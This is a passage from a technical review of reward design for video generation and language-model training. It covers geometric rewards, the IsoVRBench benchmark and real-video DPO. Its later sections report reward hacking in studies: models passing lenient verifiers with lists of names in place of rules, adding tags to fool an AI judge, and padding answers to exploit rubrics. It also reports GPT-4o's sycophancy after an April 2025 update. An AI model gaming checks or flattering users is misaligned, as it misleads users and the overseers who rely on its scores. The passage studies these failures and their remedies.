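A geometric score can also be useful without any training. Yin and colleagues generated ten videos per prompt and kept the one with the best score. Reconstruction accuracy (PSNR) rose from 19.7 to 22.7 when they selected by VIGOR's reward and to 22.5 when they selected by epipolar error.

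*FixAnything* (2026) ranks videos by how accurately standard reconstruction software can recover the camera's path from them, then trains with Flow-DPO.

### Allowing for moving objects

VGGRPO uses a network that also predicts how points move in three dimensions. It removes the moving points, builds the scene from the rest and compares depths. It averages the error over the three worst frames so that a brief failure still counts. A second reward favours smooth camera movement. This reward divides each change in the camera's velocity by the camera's speed, so a generator can't raise it by slowing the whole movement.

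An and colleagues compared the methods on the five-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2. The win rates show how often VideoReward scored a method's video above the original generator's on 200 prompts with moving subjects.

| Training | Epipolar error, static scenes | Visual quality wins | Motion quality wins | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.142 | – | – | 0.869 |
| Epipolar-DPO | 0.101 | 38.0% | 54.5% | 0.760 |
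| VideoGPA | 0.098 | 40.0% | 54.0% | 0.765 |
| VGGRPO | 0.093 | 56.5% | 66.0% | 0.842 |

In scenes with moving subjects, VideoReward scored the picture quality of Epipolar-DPO and VideoGPA below that of the original model. VGGRPO improved picture quality and kept most of the motion. Kupyn and colleagues reported gains for Epipolar-DPO on moving scenes, and the harder prompts and different generator in this comparison may explain the difference. The comparison doesn't isolate the reward, because VGGRPO trains with GRPO on fresh rollouts while the other two use DPO on a fixed set of pairs. On static scenes, the simple epipolar test remained competitive. With the smaller Wan2.1, Epipolar-DPO had the lowest epipolar error of the three, at 0.098 against 0.102 for VGGRPO.

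GeoFlow includes moving objects in its score. It uses the estimated depth and camera path to calculate how each pixel would move if the scene were rigid, and compares this with the optical flow in the video. A moving car will fail this test, so a second term checks whether objects keep the same appearance as they move.

Ackermann and colleagues trained Wan2.1 with several rewards and measured the Sampson error, which fell from 5.45 to 4.41 with a reward from the VLM Gemini, to 3.09 with an epipolar reward and to 2.71 with GeoFlow. A VLM's general judgement of consistency was evidently much less useful here than a geometric measurement. GeoFlow's lead over the epipolar reward is less certain because the two were trained differently. GeoFlow started all the videos in a group from the same noise, which made training more effective, but the epipolar reward was unstable with shared noise and needed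 different noise for each video. When GeoFlow also used different noise, its error was 3.43, higher than the epipolar reward's, though it remained slightly ahead on MEt3R, at 5.41 against 5.73.

GeoFlow also reduced motion sharply, with average optical flow falling from 6.9 pixels to 2.6. Ackermann and colleagues reply that wobbling backgrounds and drifting textures had inflated the first figure, and that Gemini rated the new videos' motion higher. Removing such faults surely accounts for some of the drop. But Gemini had instructions to penalise artefacts heavily and to give a clean static video a middling score, so its ratings are weak evidence of how much motion the videos contain. The appearance term seems to cause most of the slowdown. Average flow was 1.9 pixels after training on that term alone and 5.8 after training on the geometric term alone.

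GeoFlow can wrongly penalise scenes that don't divide neatly into a rigid background and moving objects, such as turbulent water, a large fire or a tent flapping in the wind. Opening a drawer is also a problem, because its contents have no match in earlier frames.

He, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *WorldAlign* that VGGRPO and GeoFlow use motion to identify moving objects, so they can mistake a sliding wall for a moving object and ignore or discount an error they should penalise. WorldAlign instead identifies the subject, such as a dog or a train, in the starting image and tracks it through the video. The geometric reward covers everything else, and a VLM answers yes-or-no questions about whether the subject moves as intended and keeps its shape. WorldAlign also penalises videos in which the camera moves less than a set amount.

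A single score per video is less informative for longer videos. *LoGo* (Ma, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a door that changes shape in an otherwise sound scene, which barely affects the average. Its reward divides the reconstructed space into small cubes and scores each one, much as DenseDPO labels each second of a video. Training on these local scores alone made videos blurrier and greyer, since both changes reduce the measured error, so *LoGo* combines them with a score for the whole video. On Lingbot-World-v2, a recent generator with camera controls, reconstruction accuracy (PSNR) was 16.9 before training, 17.1 with VideoGPA's reward, 18.0 with *LoGo*'s whole-video score alone and 19.0 with the combination.

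## IsoVRBench: preference labels made by altering videos

Developers make a constructed pair by deliberately damaging one of two videos, so they know the other is better. *IsoVRBench*, released in October 2026 by researchers at the University of Washington and Meta, contains 8,000 such pairs for testing reward models and a separate set of 160,000 for training them.

Ordinary pairs of clips differ in many ways, so a reward model can pick the same clip as the annotator for a different reason. Most of the constructed pairs are designed to differ in only one property, which makes the reason for the model's choice easier to identify.

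### Eight ways to make a video worse

Each pair starts from a five-second clip generated by the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2, and the original is always labeled the better video. The table lists the eight alterations. Its last two columns show how often the most accurate of nine reward models chose the original, and how often people did.

| Alteration | What the worse clip contains | Property tested | Best reward model | People |
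|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Shuffle | Six segments of the original, none in its old place | Motion | 60.8% | 100% |
| Frame Hold | 8 to 12 original frames, each repeated until the next | Motion | 71.6% | 93% |
| Motion Re-gen | New movement between 8 or 12 original frames | Motion | 84.7% | 100% |
| Attribute Edit | A new clip from a prompt with one detail changed or removed | Text alignment | 78.9% | 98% |
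| Reduced Steps | A new clip made with 8 denoising steps instead of 50 | Visual quality | 80.5% | 84% |
| Aligned Weak Gen | The original first frame, continued by a smaller generator | Overall quality | 76.3% | 98% |
| Weak Gen (5B) | A new clip from a generator with 5 billion parameters | Overall quality | 89.6% | 98% |
| Weakest Gen (1.3B) | A new clip from a generator with 1.3 billion parameters | Overall quality | 81.6% | 100% |

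For Temporal Shuffle, the team used the 1,000 clips with the most motion, because reordering a nearly still clip changes it very little. In Attribute Edit, a prompt for a red coat might become one for a blue coat. The reward model scores both clips against the original prompt, so the blue coat counts as an error. The three weaker-generator alterations can lower every aspect of quality at once, so their labels cover only overall quality.

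### What makes an alteration fair

A fair alteration must meet three conditions. People must be able to notice the change and prefer the original. The change must affect only the property under test. The altered clip must look like something a generator might produce, because otherwise a reward model could learn to spot a flaw that never occurs in practice.

To check the first condition, raters compared 45 pairs for each alteration, mixed with 64 pairs that showed the same clip twice. They rated all 64 as ties. Reduced Steps was the hardest alteration to notice.

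The second condition was difficult to check with whole videos. Motion Re-gen should change only the movement, yet raters who had a preference on picture quality chose the original in 17 of 20 pairs. The team then showed the raters single frames from the two versions of 45 clips. They called 41 pairs equal, and the other four split three to one. Unnatural movement in the videos had apparently lowered their opinion of the picture quality. Human labels for separate dimensions, such as those behind VideoReward, may be affected in the same way.

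*IsoVRBench* does not separately test the third condition. Temporal Shuffle seems the least likely to meet it, because generators rarely put whole segments of a clip in the wrong order.

### How existing reward models did

VideoReward had the highest average of the nine reward models, at 73.3%, compared with 96.4% for human raters. On shuffled clips it scored 60.8%, while the raters made no mistakes. Six of the nine models scored below 50% on these clips, worse than random guessing.

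Part of that comes from the scoring, which counts a tie as an error. The reward model LiFT can give only ten different scores and tied on 61% of all pairs, so its average was 19.5%. With ties excluded, four models remained below 50% on shuffled clips. One of them, PickScore, could hardly have done better, because it scores each frame separately without access to their order.

Using more frames helped the models detect stuttering but generally did not help them detect shuffling. Between four frames and its best setting, VideoReward gained 24.6 points on Frame Hold and 16.9 on Temporal Shuffle, where it reached 66.1%. GPT-4.1, used as an AI judge, gained 18.9 points on Frame Hold but lost 6.6 on Temporal Shuffle.

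A model's rank on five existing benchmarks also did not reliably predict how it would do on shuffled clips, with correlations between −0.15 and 0.37. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but a developer who chose a reward model by its benchmark score could easily pick one that ignores frame order.

### Frame order in general video models

General VLMs have the same weakness. In *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025) asked them whether three-second clips were running forwards or backwards. The clips showed events that look odd in reverse, such as falls, explosions and people walking. Human viewers were right 89.2% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 61.1% of the time, and GPT-5 was right 56.1% of the time. Showing GPT-4.1 all 30 frames per second instead of 4 raised its accuracy by half a percentage point.

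Many video benchmarks can't detect this weakness. *What Happens When* (2025) shuffled the frames in nine of them, and two versions of the model LLaVA-OneVision kept over 82% of their original accuracy. The models could answer most questions from what the frames showed, regardless of their order.

The models may also infer the order of frames from the position code that a VLM receives with each frame, rather than from what the frames show. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) found a model that relied on these codes more than on the visual sequence.

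Training with rule checks doesn't reliably help video-language models use the order of frames. In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, Sadhu and Cooper (2026) trained four models with GRPO, mostly on video questions with checkable answers. They then tested the original and trained models with frames in the true order, with shuffled frames and with no frames. In 38 of 41 evaluations, the true order gave no clear advantage. One model's accuracy on questions about colliding objects rose by 4.8 points with ordered frames and by 10.5 points with no video, so much of what it learned didn't depend on the video. However, the question sets may have been too small to detect a modest benefit from frame order.

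In *Not Another Text Benchmark*, Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models which of four frame sequences came before or after an event. More than half did worse than guessing. This is weaker evidence about how well models judge order, because one of the wrong options showed a different action and a model could fail by confusing the two actions. None of these tests included a leading model from late 2026, and newer models may do better.

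### Recognising the generator

Human-labelled benchmarks contain a shortcut that has little to do with watching the videos. The generators in VideoGen-RewardBench, for example, differ greatly in quality. Kling 1.5 won 80.9% of its comparisons, and EasyAnimate v4 won 16.8%. *IsoVRBench* builds a predictor that is given only the names of the two generators that made the clips in a pair. It picks the generator that won more often against the other in a separate part of the data.

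| Benchmark | Generators | Accuracy from generator names alone | VideoReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 73.2% |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2% | 50.6% |

(The VBench-2.0 row covers 2,494 pairs. On a larger set of 11,029 pairs from the same benchmark, VideoReward scores 56.3%.)

The labels may be sound, since Kling's clips probably won because they were better. But a reward model can score well by recognising the look of a strong generator, and it will then misjudge generators that were not in its training data. Recognising the generator is also useless as a reward in GRPO, because every clip in a group comes from the same generator.

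VideoReward's scores suggest that it takes this shortcut. On VBench-2.0, people chose Sora's clips in 61.9% of comparisons, but VideoReward's scores favoured them in only 47.9%. For CogVideo, the figures were 28.1% and 40.9%. VideoReward's training data included CogVideo, which won 44.8% of its comparisons there, but not Sora. VideoReward overrated both generators that it had trained on and underrated both that it hadn't. With only four generators, this pattern would arise by chance one time in eight.

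### Constructed pairs against human labels

To compare the two kinds of data, the team trained a reward model, IsoVRM-Q2, on 20,000 constructed pairs for each alteration. It has the same base model, size and design as VideoReward but used no human preference labels. The team also trained VideoReward further on the constructed pairs to produce IsoVRM-VR, which therefore learned from both kinds of data. The table shows how often each model agreed with human labels, excluding ties.

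| Benchmark | Pairs | Constructed pairs (IsoVRM-Q2) | Human labels (VideoReward) | Both (IsoVRM-VR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBench-2.0 | 11,029 | 60.1% | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 20,997 | 71.5% | 73.2% | 73.3% |
| GenAI-Bench | 1,270 | 67.9% | 69.9% | 68.2% |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 116 | 61.2% | 66.4% | 69.0% |

The constructed pairs came close to human labels on most of these tests. VideoReward led on three benchmarks, but its leads of six pairs on MJ-Bench-Video and about 25 pairs on GenAI-Bench are weak evidence. Its 1.7-point lead on VideoGen-RewardBench is meaningful because that benchmark is large, although VideoReward had the advantage of having trained on clips from the same generators.

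The win for constructed pairs on VBench-2.0 also calls for some caution, because three of the eight alterations teach a model to prefer stronger generators, which helps on a benchmark that compares generators. IsoVRM-VR exaggerated the differences between generators. Kling won 81.2% of its comparisons under IsoVRM-VR's scoring but 64.6% when people judged, and CogVideo won 9.7% rather than 28.1%. When the team removed the weaker-generator pairs from IsoVRM-Q2's training, accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 1.9 points on the other three benchmarks. The paper doesn't report the same test for VBench-2.0, the one benchmark where the model beat VideoReward.

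Both new models averaged about 96% on the alterations themselves, as high as people. But they had trained on the same eight alterations, so this shows only that they can recognise familiar kinds of damage in new videos. They also reached at least 99% on Reduced Steps, where people noticed the difference only 84% of the time. The models evidently respond to traces that many viewers don't see, so training a generator on such a reward may go partly towards removing those traces.

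Accuracy on shuffled clips rose to 84.9% for IsoVRM-Q2 and 89.5% for IsoVRM-VR, but it's unclear whether the models learned to follow the order of events. A shuffled clip jumps abruptly where two segments meet, and a model could learn just to spot the jumps. A reversed clip has no such jumps, and Matta and colleagues found that two models from the same family still had about 50% accuracy after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 forward and backward examples. Those models were trained on much less data than the IsoVRM models, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Testing the IsoVRM models on reversed clips would help settle the question.

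### The three-way human study

To test whether the three reward models could improve a generator, the team used each one to train a copy of the five-billion-parameter Wan2.2 with GRPO. Raters compared the trained generators on 80 prompts. They judged each pairing three times per prompt, so every generator took part in 480 comparisons.

| Source of the reward | VBench-2.0 score | Comparisons won by the generator |
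|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 47.3 | – |
| Human labels (VideoReward) | 49.0 | 43.3% |
| Constructed pairs (IsoVRM-Q2) | 49.8 | 55.4% |
| Both (IsoVRM-VR) | 51.5 | 51.2% |

In direct comparisons with VideoReward's generator, people preferred the IsoVRM-Q2 generator 56.2% of the time and the IsoVRM-VR generator 57.1% of the time. The standard error would be about 3.2 points if all 240 judgements in a pairing were independent, but it is somewhat larger because people judged the same clips repeatedly. The results favour constructed pairs, though a repeat with more prompts could narrow or remove the gap.

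Raters agreed with each other only 59.4% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The low agreement seems to come from different tastes rather than carelessness, because the three choices for a prompt in each round of judging nearly always fitted a single ranking. Only 5 of 240 sets of choices formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), while random choices would have produced about 60.

Human preferences and VBench-2.0 scores also put different generators first. People ranked IsoVRM-Q2's first, but it won only 54.6% of its comparisons against IsoVRM-VR's, a margin small enough to be chance. IsoVRM-VR's scored highest on VBench-2.0, but the benchmark's ranking depends heavily on one of its eighteen dimensions, which measures whether a scene stays consistent from different viewpoints. VideoReward's generator scored 33.4 on that dimension, and the other two scored about 70. Without it, IsoVRM-VR's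 lead over VideoReward's would shrink from 2.5 points to about 0.6, and IsoVRM-Q2's would average more than a point below VideoReward's.

The human study didn't include the original generator, so there is no direct evidence that people found any of the three better than the original. Training also didn't improve the VBench-2.0 score for the order of movements, which fell from 19.9 to 17.7 with IsoVRM-Q2 and to 13.8 with IsoVRM-VR. One likely reason for the lack of improvement is that the original generator seldom produced shuffled frames, so GRPO had no differences to learn from.

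### Deliberate damage and real faults

The same mismatch affects any method that relies on deliberate damage. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion*, used damaged videos to train a generator directly. Each pair ranked a real clip above a reversed, partly shuffled, blurred or recoloured copy of it. Thirty people rated the motion in the generator's videos at 2.32 out of 5 before training, 2.92 after supervised fine-tuning and 3.93 after DPO on these pairs.

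In sample videos, training with blurred and recoloured losing clips made the picture clearer but left errors in how legs moved. Training with reordered losing clips made movement smoother but the picture blurrier. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their distortions imitate real generator faults imperfectly. DPO also pushes the generator away from the whole damaged clip, and the blurred-image test by Wu and colleagues suggests this can harm its predictions for the undamaged parts. A separate reward model avoids this problem because training then rewards the generator's own clips and never pushes it away from the damaged ones.

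Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, compared deliberately introduced errors with a model's own mistakes, mainly in image captions. In one kind of pair, a program changed a single fact in a human caption, for example turning a red fence blue. The restriction to one fact mattered because when the worse caption came from a model instead, it also differed in style and length, and the resulting reward model tended to give higher scores to captions that mentioned objects missing from the picture.

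The other kind of pair came from a model's own right and wrong outputs, sorted by automatic checks. Using a reward model trained on 3,462 of these pairs to choose the best of 16 captions cut the share of captions with invented objects by 5.1 percentage points compared with the captioning model's default output. Reward models trained on edited captions brought no improvement, even though they scored higher on the benchmark VL-RewardBench, at 66.9% and 68.2% against 61.5%. The same check sorted the captions and measured the result, so the gain covers only the mistakes that this check can find.

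In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained two reward models on different sets of edits. The models scored 59.7% and 60.3% on one benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in how well they judged invented details. The choice of edits determines what the reward measures, and this difference may not show up in a benchmark score.

Altering videos can't produce preference labels for some qualities. A developer can make movement stutter or drop a detail from the prompt, but nobody has a dependable way to make a scene slightly less touching, or a joke less funny, without changing anything else. The original is also the preferred clip in every pair, so the data contain no evidence about which of two undamaged clips people would like more. Raters still had to check each kind of alteration once, though not every pair, and human judgements were also the final test of the reward models and generators.

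### Real videos as winners

A generator's own output can serve as the worse video in a pair if a better one is available. *Reg-DPO* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses real footage as the better video. A generator receives the first frame of a real clip and a description of it, then makes a continuation. The real clip is the winner and the generated one is the loser, so the loser's faults are ones that generators actually make. *RealDPO* (2025) also uses real videos as winners.

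Du and colleagues used this method because human labelling was slow and produced few useful pairs. Annotators took about ten days to label 9,788 pairs, and only 10.9% of these had both a clear difference and a good winner. The method used 996 real clips and five generators to produce 4,932 pairs without human labelling.

They used DPO to train one copy of the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 on these real-video pairs and another on the same number of human-labelled pairs. Evaluators preferred the video quality of the model trained on real-video pairs in 217 comparisons and that of the model trained on human-labelled pairs in 95, with 183 ties. The model trained on real-video pairs alone also beat one trained on both sets, by 240 to 142.

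This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human labels, because the winning clips also differed. In the labelled pairs, even the better clip was generated and had a generator's faults. Using real videos as winners also creates a risk similar to the generator-identity shortcut. Because every winner is filmed and every loser is generated, the generator may learn to copy traces of filming or compression that have nothing to do with quality.

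DPO was also unstable. In an experiment with 12,000 pairs, the error rose on winners and losers alike, which the DPO loss allows, and the generated videos developed a grid-like blur. Reg-DPO adds a supervised term to prevent this:

loss = DPO loss + r · E(A),

where E(A) is the squared prediction error on the real video. The weight r follows the strength of the DPO gradient, which shrinks as the generator learns to separate the pairs. With this term, training stayed stable. On the smaller set of pairs, evaluators preferred the video quality of Reg-DPO to that of plain DPO in 262 comparisons and the reverse in 129, with 104 ties.

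The supervised term needs to be combined with training against the losing clips. Supervised fine-tuning on the real videos alone lowered dynamic degree from 52.1 to 46.9, while Reg-DPO raised it to 54.3 and plain DPO to 56.8. Many of the generated losing clips probably had too little movement, so training against them with DPO would increase movement.

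## How models exploit each kind of reward

Rare mistakes in any reward can become common once a model learns to trigger them, as with the answer checkers described earlier. These mistakes matter more as the model optimises the reward harder.

### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models at OpenAI. They needed a true score to compare with the reward, but collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised answers for a smaller model's score and checked them with the gold model.

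The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. The shape of the curve depended on the method. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, so no weights change. The other method was PPO. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gold scores closely followed

best-of-n: d · (a − b·d),

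PPO: d · (a − b·log d).

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly errors in the reward cancel it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the gold score rises to 1 at d = 2 and falls back to 0 at d = 4. The divergence, d², is log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n, so the peak at d = 2 corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

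Larger reward models and more labels both raised gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were little better than chance. Collecting four times as many labels helped substantially, while repeating the same labels four times made no difference. A larger language model gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. These curves may not apply exactly to human labels, which contain contradictions that the gold model's labels did not.

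DPO has no separate reward model, but it is still prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using GPT-4's verdicts as the true score, found that the PPO formula also fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in the true score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of preference data to the formula, and this version explains 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

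The decline can be large in ordinary training too. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language models trained without the method's safeguard against drift had their AlpacaEval win rates fall by 8 to 9 points between the second and last of five passes over the data.

### Video scores that stop separating clips

GRPO learns from differences in reward between video clips, and those differences can be lost. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that scores bunched together during training and ties became more common.

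The GRPO formula makes this worse. Suppose four clips score 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91. Their mean is 0.905 and their standard deviation is 0.005, so their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1 would give the same advantages. If the difference of 0.01 is noise, the generator learns from it as strongly as it would from a real difference of 1. *TeleBoost* (2026) describes the same problem in large-scale video training, where scores cluster near the top of the scale once the generator improves beyond what the reward can distinguish.

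Li and colleagues trained Wan2.1 with DanceGRPO, an earlier version of GRPO for images and video, using scores from VideoReward (under the name VideoAlign). The reward repeatedly collapsed and recovered. A 72-billion-parameter VLM judge delayed the loss of differences but didn't prevent it.

When a reward is the sum of several scores, a generator can also raise the total while one score falls. When DanceGRPO optimised the sum of VideoReward's three scores, text alignment rose from −1.91 to −1.17 and motion from 0.291 to 0.302, but visual quality fell from 3.448 to 3.412.

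The team's method, TaRoS, changes the weight of each score from group to group. A score counts for more when its average passes a threshold and when it separates the clips well. With TaRoS, visual quality rose to 3.501, and the other two scores also improved on DanceGRPO's. The VBench total changed only modestly, from 79.6 before training to 79.5 with DanceGRPO and 79.8 with TaRoS. With the larger judge, DanceGRPO reached 79.7 and TaRoS 80.6.

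In a study, 65 raters preferred the visual quality of TaRoS in 52% of comparisons and that of the original generator in 17%. The study didn't include DanceGRPO, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing the weights.

### Still videos from a learned reward

In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) used a reward model that scores a video's latent directly, which saves the compute needed to decode it into frames. They froze this reward model and trained Wan2.1 against it, while continuing to train Wan2.1 on real videos to keep it stable.

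| Training step | Reward | Dynamic degree | Picture quality | Consistency of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 97.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 97.6 |

The reward rose as the videos came to have less motion. Consistency also rose, because a subject that barely moves is easy to keep the same. By step 500, the reward model scored generated latents at 0.75 on average and real ones at 0.55. Su and colleagues conclude that the generator was producing latents that the reward model's training data didn't cover, and that the scores for these no longer reflected quality.

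Without the training on real videos, the picture began to blur after about 15 updates and collapsed within 100. Another run with a frozen reward kept its motion but lost more picture quality, so the same kind of reward can fail in different ways. *FewStepRL* (2026), which trains generators that need only a few denoising steps, reports a video run in which a larger gain in training reward came with a larger loss on a separate benchmark.

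### Flattery in GPT-4o

Rewards that come directly from people can also fail. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so their ratings probably amplified the shift. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no results for the same update without the ratings,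 so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

The ratings were a different problem from an inaccurate reward model. A model that predicted every thumbs-up perfectly would still have favoured agreeable answers.

OpenAI's trial with a small group of users had a similar weakness, because it judged the update partly by thumbs ratings. The results were good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

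### Rule checks with a missing requirement

A rule check can work as written and still reward an answer that doesn't do the task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), Helff, Delfosse and colleagues asked language models to find a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A checker applies the model's answer to the trains in the puzzle and accepts it if every train gets the right direction. An answer that lists the eastbound trains by name also passes, although it contains no general rule.

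Helff and colleagues' stricter checker renames the trains and cars but leaves their colours and other properties unchanged, so a real rule still works while a list of names fails. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the simple check and failed the strict one.

GPT-5 took the shortcut on 4 of 1,000 puzzles, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano took it on 368. GPT-5 mini's count rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and 83 at high. As far as the team could tell, eight other models had not been trained with rule checks, and none of them took shortcuts. But OpenAI hasn't published how it trained its models, and two open models that were trained with rule checks also took no shortcuts.

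A controlled experiment gives better evidence of the cause. The team trained two copies of Olmo 3, an open seven-billion-parameter model, one with each checker, for about 500 steps. For the copy trained with the simple checker, the scores from the two checks diverged around step 250 and ended about 3.5 points apart, on a scale with a maximum of 10. For the copy trained with the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers one kind of puzzle, but it shows that the checker can cause the behaviour and that a stricter one can prevent it.

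A lenient checker can also let a model drop a required format. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), a mathematics model trained with an added reward for length stopped putting its answers in a box in two of three runs. The lenient checker still reported high accuracy for those two runs, but a strict one reported 16.5% and 7.7%. Many of the unboxed answers may have been right, so this failure is milder than giving a list instead of a rule. Training with the strict checker prevented the failure without lowering accuracy.

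### A grader's mistakes and a rubric's gaps

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a grader's mistakes from the effect of gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

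Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that the training grader had just started to credit and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weaker grader, most of the new credit was undeserved by the end. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. In the earlier school letter example, this would mean giving full credit to an answer that stated the new sports day but not the old one. Both graders made much the same kinds of mistake, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many.

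The difference also appeared on HealthBench, which was not used in training. The model trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger grader was still improving when training ended.

Even the stronger grader couldn't make up for gaps in the rubrics. The panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when it judged without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

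The likely reason is that 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. A model could raise its score by adding more facts and disclaimers, and its answers did become longer and contain more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test rubrics with more weight on faults, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Weng and colleagues' rubric reward includes a mark for the whole answer, which might catch some of these problems.

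### Failures and fixes side by side

Measured proxies have failed in similar ways. Le and colleagues saw objects vanish when they rewarded only constant acceleration, and Kupyn and colleagues had to guard against still and oversaturated videos.

| Reward | What the model exploited | What stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned video reward | Nearly still videos scored highly | Updating the reward model and tying it to real videos |
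| Users' thumbs ratings | Users sometimes liked flattery | OpenAI withdrew the update |
| Rule check on logic puzzles | A list of names passed as a rule | A stricter check with new names |
| Rubric with a weak grader | Partly met criteria earned full credit | A stronger grader, though not completely |
| Rubric with a strong grader | Longer answers earned more despite new errors | No fix tested |
| Constant acceleration | A vanished object has no motion to penalise | A second penalty, which prevented about half the loss of motion |
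| Epipolar error | Still videos have no geometric error | A term for variation over time, which prevented about two thirds of the loss |
| Epipolar error with neural matching | Strong colours improved the score | Hand-designed point matching |

Learned rewards, measured rewards and human labels can all favour stillness, so a separate measure of motion is worth tracking whatever the reward.

### How well the remedies work

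Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*, compared the usual KL penalty with a different remedy. Gradient regularisation maximises

average reward − γ · ‖g‖²,

where g is the gradient of the average reward with respect to the model's weights and γ sets the strength of the penalty. A large gradient means that a tiny change to the weights would change the reward a lot. The idea is that a good answer should still score well after a small change, while a mistaken high score may depend on one exact trick of formatting. The penalty therefore steers training away from narrow peaks in the reward.

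The team trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on school word problems. The reward for a correct answer came from either a rule check or a small AI judge that could see the reference answer. The table shows true accuracy on the test problems.

| Remedy | Rule check, 0.5B model | Rule check, 1.5B model | AI judge, 0.5B model | AI judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
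| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the AI judge and no penalty, the larger model ended far below its starting accuracy. The smaller model added brackets and invented tags that led the judge to accept wrong answers. Gradient regularisation recovered most of the lost accuracy and added little time. In a similar experiment, it lengthened a weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

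Gradient regularisation also did better than the KL penalty with a learned reward model. A three-billion-parameter model won 44% of comparisons with reference answers after training without a penalty, 53% with the KL penalty and 59% with gradient regularisation. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could still favour a mistaken reward that doesn't depend on exact wording. Flattery may be one example, since users could like an agreeable answer however the model phrased it.

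Evidence on the KL penalty is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, so it acted like early stopping, though they cautioned that this could depend on their settings. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, the penalty preserved image quality without lowering the final reward. The results may differ because Gao's reward models scored the whole answer, whereas a check on objects or lettering leaves out more of the qualities that the penalty can preserve.

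A second reward helps when it measures something the first one misses, as with the vanishing objects. But in the word-problem experiments, when there was no penalty, a separate reward for correct formatting steered the smaller model's training away from getting the answer right. OpenAI's thumbs ratings, also an additional reward, seem to have made matters worse.

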